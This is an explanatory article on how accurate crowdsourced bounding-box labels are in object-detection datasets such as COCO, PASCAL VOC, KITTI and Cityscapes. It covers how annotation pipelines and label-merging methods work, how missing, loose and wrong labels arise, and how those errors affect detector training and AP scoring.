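# Crowdsourced labels for object detection: how accurate they are and how their errors affect trained detectors and their scores

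## How a detector is trained and scored on human-drawn boxes

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding and naming the objects in an image. An object detector takes an image and returns a list of bounding boxes, which are upright rectangles that each enclose one object. Each box has a class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence, which is a number used to rank the detector's boxes from most to least certain. Object detectors are used in self-driving cars and to find tumours in medical scans, among other applications.

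Detectors learn this skill from photographs in which people, often paid crowd workers or volunteers, have drawn boxes around the objects and given each box a class. Researchers call these labels "ground truth", but "reference labels" is a safer name because developers treat them as correct whether or not they are. Developers train a detector on some of the labelled images and score it on others, so human mistakes can affect both training and scoring.

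Six public datasets come up again and again in research on such mistakes:

- PASCAL VOC: Flickr photographs with boxes for 20 everyday classes, which trained annotators drew for a yearly contest that ended in 2012.
- KITTI: street scenes for research on self-driving, with 7,481 labelled training images.
- Cityscapes: city streets, 2,975 training and 500 validation images, with boxes that come from outlines of the objects.
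- COCO: everyday scenes with 80 classes, in 118,000 training, 5,000 validation and 41,000 test images; its boxes come from outlines that crowd workers drew.
- LVIS: a fresh labelling of COCO's photographs with more than 1,000 classes.
- Open Images: 1.9 million images with 15 million boxes in 600 classes.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for KITTI and Cityscapes, and *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) gives those for COCO, LVIS and Open Images.

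### What a detector learns from a box

During training, a program runs the detector on an image, compares the output with the reference labels and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to bring the next output closer to those labels. The detector learns what an object is from the box's class label and where the object ends from the box's edges.

The detector also learns from the rest of the image, because regions without a box normally serve as examples of background. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues note in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that a detector which slides a window across the image encounters many thousands of windows without the object for every window that contains it. If an annotator skips a dog, the detector therefore loses one example of a dog and is normally also trained to treat that dog as background.

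For this reason, most detection datasets are meant to be annotated exhaustively, with a box for every instance of every listed class. LVIS and Open Images relax this rule because checking every image for hundreds of classes would take too much work. In LVIS, each class has its own subset of images, and annotation of that class is meant to be exhaustive only in that subset.

Everingham and colleagues point out that a rectangular box fits a bus well but fits poorly around a person with outstretched arms or an aeroplane taking off. They chose it anyway because annotators can draw it fairly quickly.

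### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Penquitt and colleagues sort label errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. Boxes around nothing make a fourth kind. In full:

- A missing label is an object of a listed class that is visible in the image but has no box.
- A loose box sits on the right object but has its edges in the wrong place, whether too wide, too tight or shifted.
- A wrong class is a well-placed box that names the wrong kind of object.
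- A spurious label is a box where there is no object of the listed classes.

Whether something counts as an error depends on the dataset's own rules. PASCAL VOC has no class for lamps, so a table lamp without a box is not a missing label there. In COCO, workers outlined the first 10 to 15 instances of a class in an image and then painted over the rest as a single "crowd" (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Open Images uses one box for a group of five or more. Under these rules, a banana inside such a group region needs no box of its own. KITTI has "don't care" regions, and the VOC organisers flagged some objects as "difficult" because they were too small, too poorly lit or too hard to recognise without the surrounding scene. Anyone who counts missing labels first has to decide how to treat all these cases, and that decision can change the count a great deal.

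### When a detection counts as right

Two people who box the same dog will rarely draw exactly the same rectangle, and neither will a person and a program. Scoring therefore needs a measure of how nearly two boxes agree. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a reference box is 100 pixels wide and a detection of the same size lies 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 90 columns of pixels and together cover 110, so their IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. The same shift on a box 20 pixels wide gives 10/30, or 0.33.

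PASCAL VOC accepts a detection when the IoU exceeds 0.5. Everingham and colleagues deliberately set that threshold low to allow for inaccuracies in the reference boxes. A detection shifted sideways by just under a third of the box's width still passes. COCO repeats the scoring at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At 0.95, a detection on a 100-pixel-wide object can be shifted sideways by only about two and a half pixels, which leaves very little room for human imprecision in the reference boxes.

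The next step is to match detections to reference labels. COCO's scoring code, which Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote in 2015, does this for one class in one image at a time. It goes through the detections from most to least confident and pairs each with the reference label it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches the threshold and the label isn't already matched. Matched detections count as true positives, unmatched detections as false positives, and unmatched reference labels as false negatives. Five detections of one labeled dog therefore count as one true positive and four false positives.

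*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolkit for analysing detectors' errors, describes the rule as giving the label to the eligible detection with the highest overlap, whereas COCO's code gives it to the most confident one.

Benchmarks exclude some detections from scoring. COCO counts a detection that matches a crowd region as neither right nor wrong, and VOC treats detections of its "difficult" objects the same way. LVIS flags images in which annotators could not box every instance of a class. In those images, Gupta and colleagues do not count false positives for that class, but they do count labeled instances that the detector misses.

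Scoring compares the detector's boxes with the human-drawn boxes. A detection without a matching label therefore counts as a false positive, even if there is an object there.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a reference label. Recall is the share of reference labels that the detector finds. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

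precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = TP / number of reference labels

Chavali, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) stress in *Object-Proposal Evaluation Protocol is 'Gameable'* that recall covers only the objects that somebody annotated. Nobody can calculate true recall, the share of all real objects that the detector finds, without searching the images again for objects that the annotators missed. An object with neither a reference label nor a detection is not counted in TP, FP or FN.

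Both numbers depend on how far down the confidence ranking one goes. Accepting more doubtful boxes can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one figure, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A small example shows the arithmetic. An image set has four reference labels of one class, and the detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence:

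| Detection | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each right detection adds a quarter to recall, at the precision that holds when it arrives:

AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

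The detector missed the fourth object, so the last quarter of recall adds nothing to the score. The fifth detection is wrong but doesn't lower the score, because it comes after the last correct one.

Benchmarks smooth the curve before measuring the area under it. At each level of recall, they use the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. Smoothing doesn't change the sum above, but it matters when mistakes come early in the ranking. Confident false positives lower AP the most. If the wrong third detection had been the most confident of the five, AP would have fallen to 0.56 with smoothing.

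The benchmarks also differ in which points on the precision-recall curve they use to calculate AP. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the contest, that VOC used eleven evenly spaced recall levels until 2009 and every point on the curve from 2010, because eleven levels were too crude to separate methods with low AP. COCO's code uses 101 levels. In the example, the three conventions give APs of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.69.

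A detector's overall AP on a dataset is the average over the dataset's classes and, in COCO, over the ten IoU thresholds. Many papers call this mAP, for "mean", and write AP50 for the score at the 0.5 threshold alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes the COCO average as the community's standard measure of progress. Bolya and colleagues point out that a single AP figure combines the ability to find objects with the ability to locate their edges, which some applications need more than others. A doctor can correct the outline of a tumour once the software has found it, but a robot's gripper needs the edges in the right place.

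AP also requires a ranking of the boxes, which not every model provides. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) reports COCO scores for a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes its boxes as text. The researchers ranked each box by the share of the image it covers instead of by a confidence score.

Average recall (AR) does not measure precision. For each IoU threshold, the scoring code takes the recall at the end of the detector's list, then averages over thresholds and classes. Suppose the three right detections in the example have IoUs of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.63. They pass nine, seven and three of COCO's ten thresholds. That makes 19 passes out of a possible 40, so AR is 0.475. The two wrong detections do not affect it. A detector could therefore gain recall by covering the image in boxes, so the code limits how many detections it counts per class in each image and reports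 AR for limits of 1, 10 and 100.

### Two routes from a bad label to harm

A label error in the training images changes what the detector learns, which can affect its predictions on any image it later processes, including correctly labeled ones. If the error is in the test images instead, only the detector's score changes.

| Label error | In the training images | In the test images |
|---|---|---|
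| Missing label | The object serves as background | A correct detection of the object counts as a false positive |
| Loose box | The detector learns misplaced edges | An accurate detection may fall below the IoU threshold |
| Wrong class | The object serves as an example of another class | A correct detection counts as a false positive, and the label as a false negative |
| Spurious label | Background serves as an object | A detector that rightly returns no box there gets a false negative |

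Experimenters can separate the effect of label errors on training from their effect on scoring. One way is to train on flawed labels and test on corrected ones. Another is to use an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects described in text and can work on a dataset without training on it. If such a detector has never trained on KITTI's labels, errors in those labels can affect only its score.

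LabelMe is an online collection in which volunteers box whatever they like. Everingham and colleagues, who organised the early VOC benchmark, considered it very valuable for training but unsuitable for VOC-style testing, because incomplete labels do not allow accurate estimates of precision and recall.

The effects of label errors on training and on scoring are usually hard to separate, because the training and test labels tend to come from the same process. Lin and colleagues labelled COCO's photographs through one crowdsourcing pipeline and divided the 2014 release into roughly half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They removed near-duplicates across the parts and grouped images by photographer and date, which helps to make the test photographs new to the detector, but the test labels still reflect the same annotators' habits as the training labels. The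 same is true of the 2007 edition of VOC, whose annotators all worked at a single event in Leeds, under one set of guidelines, to keep the labels consistent.

How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. A detector cannot learn to predict random slips of the mouse, because one slip gives no clue to the next. But if annotators regularly leave out people beyond a certain distance, or draw the box for a car without its mirrors, the same omission appears in both the training and test labels. A detector that has learned this habit will then agree with the test labels where both are wrong.

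## How crowds draw boxes and how several annotators are combined

Combining several people's labels for the same image reduces the effect of any one person's mistakes. But annotators have to find the objects, name them and mark their edges, and extra opinions on one of these tasks don't help much with the others. Finding objects is the hardest task to check, because a missed object leaves no box for a second person to review.

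### COCO's pipeline

Lin and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each worker only one part of the job. The whole job took more than 70,000 hours of work.

The first stage was category labelling. It would have been too expensive to ask a yes-or-no question about every image for each of the 91 classes on the original list, so the interface grouped the classes into 11 families, such as animals and vehicles. A worker who saw no animals could skip every animal class at once. For each class present, the worker dragged an icon onto one example of it. Eight workers labelled each image, and a class counted as present if any of them reported it.

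The next stage was instance spotting. For each class found in an image, eight workers placed a cross on every instance they could see, up to ten. The interface showed them one instance from the previous stage as a starting point and included a magnifying glass for small objects.

A single worker then traced the outline of each instance. Tracing took 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 80 seconds each, and only about one worker in three passed the training task. Several crosses could mark the same object, so Lin and colleagues handed out the tracing tasks one after another and skipped any cross that an outline already covered.

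In the final verification step, workers looked at those outlines in grids of 64 and picked out the poor ones. Each grid contained four outlines known to be bad, and a worker had to catch at least three of them to complete the task. Three workers checked each outline at first. If any of them objected, two more checked it, and the outline was kept only if at least four of the five approved it. Rejected objects were sent back to be traced again. In crowded images, workers finished by painting the group regions.

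Different errors can slip through at each stage:

- If all eight workers overlook a class in the first stage, nobody looks for its instances in the second, and every one of them ends up without a label.
- If all eight overlook a single object during spotting, that object gets no outline.
- If a careless outline spills over a neighbouring object, it can cover the neighbour's cross, and the neighbour may never get an outline of its own.
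- If the verifiers are too generous, a bad outline survives and produces a loose box.

False reports do less damage than omissions in this design, because the person tracing can say that there is no such object. But no new worker checks the finished image at the end for objects that still lack an outline.

### Can eight people miss the same object?

Lin and colleagues tested the category stage against seven experts, all co-authors of the paper, and took the experts' majority vote as the correct answer. Eight Mechanical Turk workers together found more of the classes than any single expert, and recall levelled off at nine or ten workers. Lin and colleagues estimated from the rise in recall as they added workers that eight people find over 99% of the classes that later stages don't reject.

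This is good evidence about classes but much weaker evidence about boxes, because a worker who marks one person in a busy street gets full credit for the "person" category even if they miss twenty others. The test also treats a class as absent if most of the experts overlooked it.

Lin and colleagues also give a short argument from probability. Suppose that each worker has a chance p of marking an object, and that p is at least one half. Then

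P(all eight miss it) = (1 − p)^8 ≤ 0.5^8 ≈ 0.004

They make this argument for category labelling and say that a similar one applies to instance spotting. The argument implies that only about one object in 250 would be missed by all eight workers.

Multiplying the eight probabilities is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that one worker missing an object doesn't make the next worker more likely to miss it. Some objects are harder to find than others, and that alone can make the result wrong. If half of the objects in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and each worker finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then a worker finds half of all objects on average. Eight workers together miss almost none of the easy objects, but they miss 0.9^8, or 43%, of the hard ones. In total they miss about 21.5% of the objects, more than fifty times the 0.4% from the formula.

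Lin and colleagues partly guard against this by limiting the claim to "unambiguous" examples, which a worker has more than a 50% chance of marking. The bound is reasonable for those examples, but it may not hold for small, dark or half-hidden objects, which are the most likely to go unlabelled.

Experimental evidence suggests that workers' misses have common causes. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to box every face in 140 photographs from Open Images, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. As the number of faces rose, workers found a smaller share of them and spent less time on each. They also did worse on small faces. If a crowded scene lowers every worker's recall, the eight workers who look at it will tend to fail together.

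### Draw, verify, check coverage

COCO's spotting stage asks eight people the same question. Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, instead preferred to have one worker draw a box and another verify it. They observed that drawing a box is much harder and slower than answering a multiple-choice question, so this approach is cheaper than collecting several boxes and merging them.

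Crowd workers can draw boxes in a three-step loop. One worker draws a box around a single instance of a class. A second judges whether the box is good enough. A third looks at the whole image and says whether any instance of the class still lacks a box, and if so, the loop starts again. ImageNet, a very large image collection, used this method for its detection labels. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) reports median times of 25.5 seconds to draw a box, 9.0 seconds to verify it and 7.8 seconds to check for missing boxes.

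Unlike COCO's pipeline, this one includes an explicit search for missing labels. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, Su and colleagues found that 97.9% of images were correctly covered. The ImageNet images averaged only about 1.5 objects, so the third worker's question was usually easy. The question is harder to answer for a street scene with thirty cars, and a single wrong answer of "nothing left" ends the loop.

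Hettiachchi and colleagues tried a related workflow on their face photographs. Each worker could add up to three boxes, adjust earlier ones or declare the image finished. The researchers scored the result by the average IoU over all the real faces, counting a missed face as zero. This workflow scored 55.6 out of 100, against a baseline of 73.7 when one worker boxed the whole image alone. The cause isn't clear, but the researchers suggest that workers may have mistaken the task for simple verification and declared images finished too early. Changing how workers were paid didn't help. Slipping in images with known answers and immediately showing workers their mistakes scored 75.5, and was the only one of the initial methods to beat the baseline.

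People are lenient when they verify boxes. Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, cite earlier experiments in which crowd workers accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5, which is too low to pass even PASCAL VOC's generous test.

Verifiers may also accept more boxes that are too large than boxes that are too small. Strafforello and colleagues showed 123 people objects from COCO photographs, each with a detector's box at five different sizes, and asked which box best identified the object. People chose boxes enlarged to 1.5 or 2 times the original area more often than the original or a smaller one. A box with twice the area of a perfect one has an IoU of only 0.5. The study asked about identifying the object rather than fitting it tightly, so verifiers with strict instructions may behave differently.

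### Clicking the four extreme points

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to make good boxes easier to draw. In the usual method, an annotator clicks where one corner of the box should be and drags the mouse to the opposite corner. For most objects the corner lies in empty background, so the annotator has to imagine where the top and side edges would meet, and usually has to adjust the box afterward.

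In extreme clicking, the annotator clicks on the highest, lowest, left-most and right-most points of the object. A program then puts one edge of the box through each point. This took about 7 seconds per box, compared with 34.5 seconds for drawing and verifying a box the older way.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had crowd workers redraw boxes for objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012 by extreme clicking. They found that the new boxes were as good as the originals and that detectors trained on them were as accurate. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that the new boxes had an average IoU of 88% with VOC's own. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that Google's in-house annotators later used extreme clicking to draw 90% of the boxes in that much larger dataset, at an average of 7.4 seconds per box.

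To qualify, crowd workers had to label five test images with every click inside an accepted area, which extended about 10 pixels outside the object and up to 20 pixels inside it. A worker could therefore place the top edge 20 pixels too low and still pass. On an object 100 pixels tall, that error alone lowers the IoU to 0.80, and on a smaller object it lowers the IoU further. After qualifying, workers labelled images in batches of ten, with one hidden test image in each batch.

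The experiment does not address missing labels, because workers marked only one object per class in each image. The 7 seconds therefore include the time to mark an object's edges but not the time to search for other instances.

### Correcting boxes that a model proposes

Letting a detector draw the boxes and asking people to fix them is faster still. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* to label traffic-camera images from Bengaluru, India. Paid experts first labelled about 3,000 images. The researchers trained a detector on most of these and used it to propose boxes on new images. More than 550 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, then corrected the proposals in an online contest with leaderboards and prizes.

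Volunteers could move a box, change its class, delete it or add a new one. About five people worked on each image. Five of every fifteen images were "gold" images, for which the organisers already had expert labels, and a team's accuracy on them helped to decide whether it advanced. The first release covers 26,646 images, for which volunteers submitted about 1.8 million boxes between them. They changed few of the proposals:

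| What volunteers did | Share of annotations |
|---|---|
| Left the proposal unchanged | about 83% |
| Changed the class | 7.34% |
| Deleted the box | 6.74% |
| Moved the edges | 1.64% |
| Added a new box | 1.28% |

Volunteers deleted about five boxes for every one they added. If the last figure is a share of the 1.8 million boxes, they added about 23,000, or roughly one for every six times a volunteer worked through an image. The researchers had chosen these busy scenes because they were difficult and several detectors disagreed about them.

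The detector may have already found nearly everything, or volunteers may have reacted to what was on the screen and done little searching of their own. A wrong box is already visible, but to find a missing one, the volunteer has to inspect the parts of the image where the detector found nothing. The editing figures can't separate these explanations, but a comparison with expert labels can help.

Proposals also affect errors in class labels and box fit. Volunteers can accept the suggested class when they are unsure, and they may not bother to adjust a slightly loose box.

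### From several boxes to one

Once several people have labelled an image, a program merges their boxes into a single set of reference labels. It first groups the boxes that refer to the same object, then combines their edges and chooses a class.

In the Bengaluru data, the first step was mostly easy, because every proposed box carried an identification number that stayed with it while volunteers edited it. Boxes that volunteers added had no such number. Sharma and colleagues treated two of these as the same object if their IoU was at least 0.6. This rule can fail in two ways:

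- Two annotators may box the same small object a little differently. If the boxes are 20 pixels wide, a sideways difference of more than 5 pixels brings the IoU below 0.6, and the program can count one vehicle as two.
- Two vehicles may overlap so much in the image that boxes around them pass the threshold, and the program merges them into one.

Sharma and colleagues averaged the coordinates of each edge. If three people put the left edge of a car at 100, 104 and 111 pixels, the merged edge lies at 105. Averaging works well against random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the annotators share. It can also dilute a good correction. If four of five volunteers leave a proposed edge alone and the fifth correctly moves it by 20 pixels, the merged edge moves by only 4. Sharma and colleagues note that their averaged boxes generally stayed very close to the detector's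 proposals.

Each box received the class label that most volunteers had chosen, with ties broken at random. The researchers also tried STAPLE, a method from medical imaging that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives reliable annotators more weight. Detectors trained on the majority vote performed better.

A merging rule also sets how many annotators must draw a box before the program keeps it, and this number strongly affects how many objects go unlabeled. Suppose that each of five annotators independently has a 30% chance of spotting a distant motorcycle. If one box is enough, the motorcycle gets a label 83% of the time. If three of the five must agree, it gets one only 16% of the time. COCO's first stage used the permissive rule and left later workers to remove the false alarms. A majority rule removes false alarms immediately, but it also removes many correct labels for hard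 objects.

### Bayesian Detector Combination

Simple averaging and voting treat a careful annotator and a careless one alike. Some earlier methods tried to do better. *Lean Crowdsourcing* (2017), for instance, models both the skill of each worker and the difficulty of each image. Tan, Isupova and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations*, go further and estimate each annotator's habits while training the detector itself. The method needs no expert labels, because it uses the detector's own predictions as the standard of comparison. It repeats the following steps:

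1. Train the detector for one pass through the images, using the current merged labels. At the start, these rest on default assumptions about the annotators.
2. Run the detector on the training images and match each human box to one prediction. The best match is a prediction that gives a high probability to the annotator's class, overlaps the human box well and has similar coordinates. Several people's boxes can match the same prediction.
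3. Update the estimate of each annotator's box errors.
4. Update the estimate of each annotator's class errors.
5. Merge the human labels again with the new estimates, and return to the first step.

For box errors, the program compares each human box with its matched prediction. It records how far apart the centres are, horizontally and vertically, and the ratios of the widths and heights. It then fits a bell curve to each of these four quantities for each annotator. The curve's mean captures a habit, such as always drawing boxes too wide, and its variance captures inconsistency. The estimated mean is

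new mean = (prior mean + M × average error) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of the annotator's boxes with a match. The starting assumption therefore counts as much as one extra box and soon loses its influence.

The program uses the mean to correct the annotator's boxes. It then takes a weighted average of the corrected boxes, in which each annotator's weight is one divided by their variance. Suppose one annotator has a variance of 4 and puts the centre of a car at 100 pixels, while another has a variance of 16 and puts it at 110. The first counts four times as much, so the merged centre is at 102 instead of the unweighted average of 105.

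For class errors, each annotator has a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. The program combines these tables with the detector's own opinion. In simplified form, the score for class j is

score(j) = detector's probability of j × the chance of each annotator's answer if j is true

Suppose the detector gives van and truck a probability of 0.5 each. Anna answers "van", which she does for 90% of vans and 20% of trucks. Ben answers "truck", which he does for 60% of trucks and 40% of vans. The score for a van is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18, and for a truck it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. A majority vote would be tied, but this method gives the van a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 75%. The detector then trains on that probability instead of a single label.

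Tan and colleagues tested the method on real chest X-rays and on simulated crowds. Seventeen radiologists had labelled the 15,000 training X-rays, with at least three looking at each, and a panel of five had agreed on the test labels. For the simulations, deep learning models imitated annotators of varying skill on VOC and COCO images. The largest crowd had 1,000 members, including 20 experts and 100 who answered at random. The table gives the AP of three detectors, called YOLOv7, Faster R-CNN and EVA, after training on differently merged labels:

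| Data and detector | All boxes, unmerged | Majority vote | Bayesian Detector Combination | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, YOLOv7 (IoU threshold 0.4) | 17.4 | 13.9 | 19.2 | not available |
| VOC, 10 average annotators, YOLOv7 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 54.8 | 65.3 |
| COCO, 1,000 mixed annotators, YOLOv7 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 48.6 |
| COCO, 1,000 mixed annotators, Faster R-CNN | 21.4 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 35.7 |
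| COCO, 1,000 mixed annotators, EVA | 51.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 58.8 |

The new method beats majority voting in every row, but by widely varying amounts. On COCO with Faster R-CNN, the gain is only 0.1 points, even though the method's merged labels were far closer to the originals than majority voting's. The gain is largest when annotators are bad. When all 25 simulated annotators of VOC images had poor skill, the method led majority voting by 18.5 points.

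On the X-rays, majority voting did worse than no merging at all. This is probably because radiologists often disagree about whether an abnormality is there, so a majority rule discards findings that only one of three has marked.

Two features of the method limit how well it can correct mistakes that annotators share. It compares annotators with a detector trained on their own labels. If everyone draws boxes too wide, the detector will learn to do so too, and nobody will appear to have a bias. The method also creates a merged label only where at least one person drew a box, so a car that all the annotators overlooked stays unlabelled even if the detector finds it. Boxes that few people drew count for less in training, which is sensible protection against false alarms but reduces the influence of objects that are hard to see.

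### High agreement with many missing vehicles

The Bengaluru project later produced a larger dataset, which shows that annotators can agree with each other and still miss objects. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) describes 45,986 traffic-camera images with about 482,000 merged boxes in 14 vehicle classes. Between three and nine volunteers corrected a detector's proposed boxes on each image, and the researchers merged the results with the same averaging and voting.

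They measured agreement on the classes with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several annotators with what they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. BMD-45 reached a kappa of about 0.862, which researchers normally regard as strong. The majority label was also stable, matching the final label 94.3% of the time with only two annotators and 98.2% with five.

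Sharma and colleagues then compared the merged labels with expert labels on the gold images. They report 78.4% true positives, 5.9% false positives and 15.7% false negatives. The false negatives are vehicles that the experts marked but the merged labels lacked.

These three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of all the boxes in either set. If so, the experts' boxes make up 94.1% of the total, and the crowd missed 15.7 of those 94.1 points, or about one in six. Some of these misses might be loose boxes or wrong classes that failed to match an expert's label. But each such mismatch would also leave a false positive, and false positives make up only 5.9 points. At least 9.8 points must therefore be vehicles with no box of their own in the merged labels, which is about one in ten of the vehicles the experts marked. The gap could be larger on new images, because the detector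 that made the proposals had trained on most of the gold images.

A kappa of 0.86 is compatible with a miss rate of one in six because kappa was calculated on the classes that volunteers gave to boxes, so it leaves out vehicles without a box. If an image contains ten vehicles and five annotators all box the same eight and give them the same classes, kappa is 1, and it would still be 1 if they had boxed only four.

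The shared proposals make agreement even less informative. All the volunteers started from the same boxes and suggested classes, so two people who changed nothing would agree completely and leave out the same vehicles. This makes it less likely that volunteers in the earlier release added so few boxes simply because the detector had found everything.

For BMD-45's test set, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,000 images with the most annotators, which they considered the most reliably labeled, and kept the 5,110 most difficult. The extra annotators make the class labels on these images more dependable. But the images are also the most crowded, and workers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study overlooked the most faces in crowded photographs.

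## How many labels are missing, loose or wrong

Missing labels are the most common label error in the main detection datasets, and most of the unlabeled objects are small, partly hidden or crowded. Loose boxes are the second most common error, and wrong classes are rare. The numbers for each error are much less certain than this ranking because they depend on which objects the annotators were supposed to box. The ranking is also different for larger objects.

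### The 2026 re-annotation of four datasets

Penquitt and colleagues published the broadest recount in September 2026. They paid a crowdsourcing company in India for 5,000 hours of work on COCO, PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and KITTI. Annotators relabelled the validation images of COCO and Cityscapes, the training and validation images of VOC 2012, and all of KITTI's training images. On Cityscapes' training images, they kept the original boxes and added boxes only for objects that had none.

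The work went through four stages:

1. For each class in each image, three annotators in turn put a point on every instance they could find. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
2. One annotator drew a tight box around the object at each point, and a second checked and corrected it. Experts then searched for objects that still had no box, in all images of some datasets and in selected images of others.
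3. At least 11 annotators looked at each box together with a suggested class, which was the class that the point was meant to mark. They could accept it, choose another class or answer "can't solve".
4. Experts went through overlapping boxes and merged duplicates. Some objects, including the most doubtful ones, received further votes, up to 44 in all.

Each object therefore has a share of votes for each class, which the researchers call a soft label. They count an object only if one class received more than half of the votes.

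To check the result, three experts divided up a random sample of 600 images from each dataset, or all 500 validation images for Cityscapes. They counted the visible objects that the original and the new labels lacked:

| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Change | Objects missed by original labels | Objects missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
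| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels at least halved the miss rate but are still incomplete. In COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones. The researchers reviewed these boxes by hand and accepted 2,037 as objects that belonged in the dataset. After they restored the boxes whose class won a clear majority in a further vote, COCO's miss rate fell from 6.1% to 3.6%.

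The experts can miss objects too, and only one of them looked at each image. An object that the expert and both sets of labels missed doesn't appear in any of these figures.

The same review gives a rough idea of how common spurious labels are. The researchers rejected the other 1,020 of those COCO boxes, or 2.8% of the original labels. Some enclosed no object of a listed class, and others were too coarse to keep. In VOC they rejected only 54, or 0.2%.

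### Counting each type of error

Penquitt and colleagues then had a program sort the differences between the old and new labels by how much the boxes overlap:

- A new box is a missing label if its IoU with every original box is 0.1 or less.
- It points to a loose box if it has no match but overlaps an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- It points to a wrong class if it matches an original box with an IoU above 0.7 but the classes differ.

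They counted errors in two ways. The broad count takes objects of any size whose class won at least half of the votes. The strict count takes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class won at least 80%. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original boxes:

| Dataset | Missing, broad | Loose, broad | Wrong class, broad | Missing, strict | Loose, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
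| KITTI | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Missing labels are the largest group of errors in every dataset in the broad count. In the strict count, loose boxes outnumber missing labels in KITTI, COCO and VOC, and in the part of Cityscapes that annotators relabelled from scratch. The strict count therefore doesn't support Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that missing labels are the main source of label errors. The two counts differ mostly because of object size. Of the 16,219 missing labels in COCO's broad count, only 3,182 belong to objects at least 40 pixels tall.

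The program can also report a missing label as a loose one. If an annotator boxed one of two people standing close together and skipped the other, the skipped person's new box may overlap the neighbour's original box with an IoU of 0.2, and the program then reports a loose box. In Cityscapes' training images, annotators did not redraw any original boxes, yet the program reported 1,130 loose ones. Most of these reports probably come from skipped objects next to labelled ones.

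The method undercounts loose boxes. It counts an original box as correct even if its IoU with the new box is 0.6, although a detection with that overlap would fail seven of COCO's ten IoU thresholds.

### Which objects go without a box

Five classes account for 78% of COCO's net increase in boxes:

| Class in COCO's validation images | Original boxes | New boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 |
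| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 |
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 |
| Chair | 1,791 | 2,892 |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 |

These objects often come in crowds, rows or heaps. On a bookshelf, for instance, the original labels often include a few single books or one coarse box around many. The counts for cats, fire hydrants and laptops hardly changed. In the street scenes, the number of labelled bicycles in Cityscapes' validation images rose by 59%, and the number of labelled seated people in KITTI rose from 222 to 1,030.

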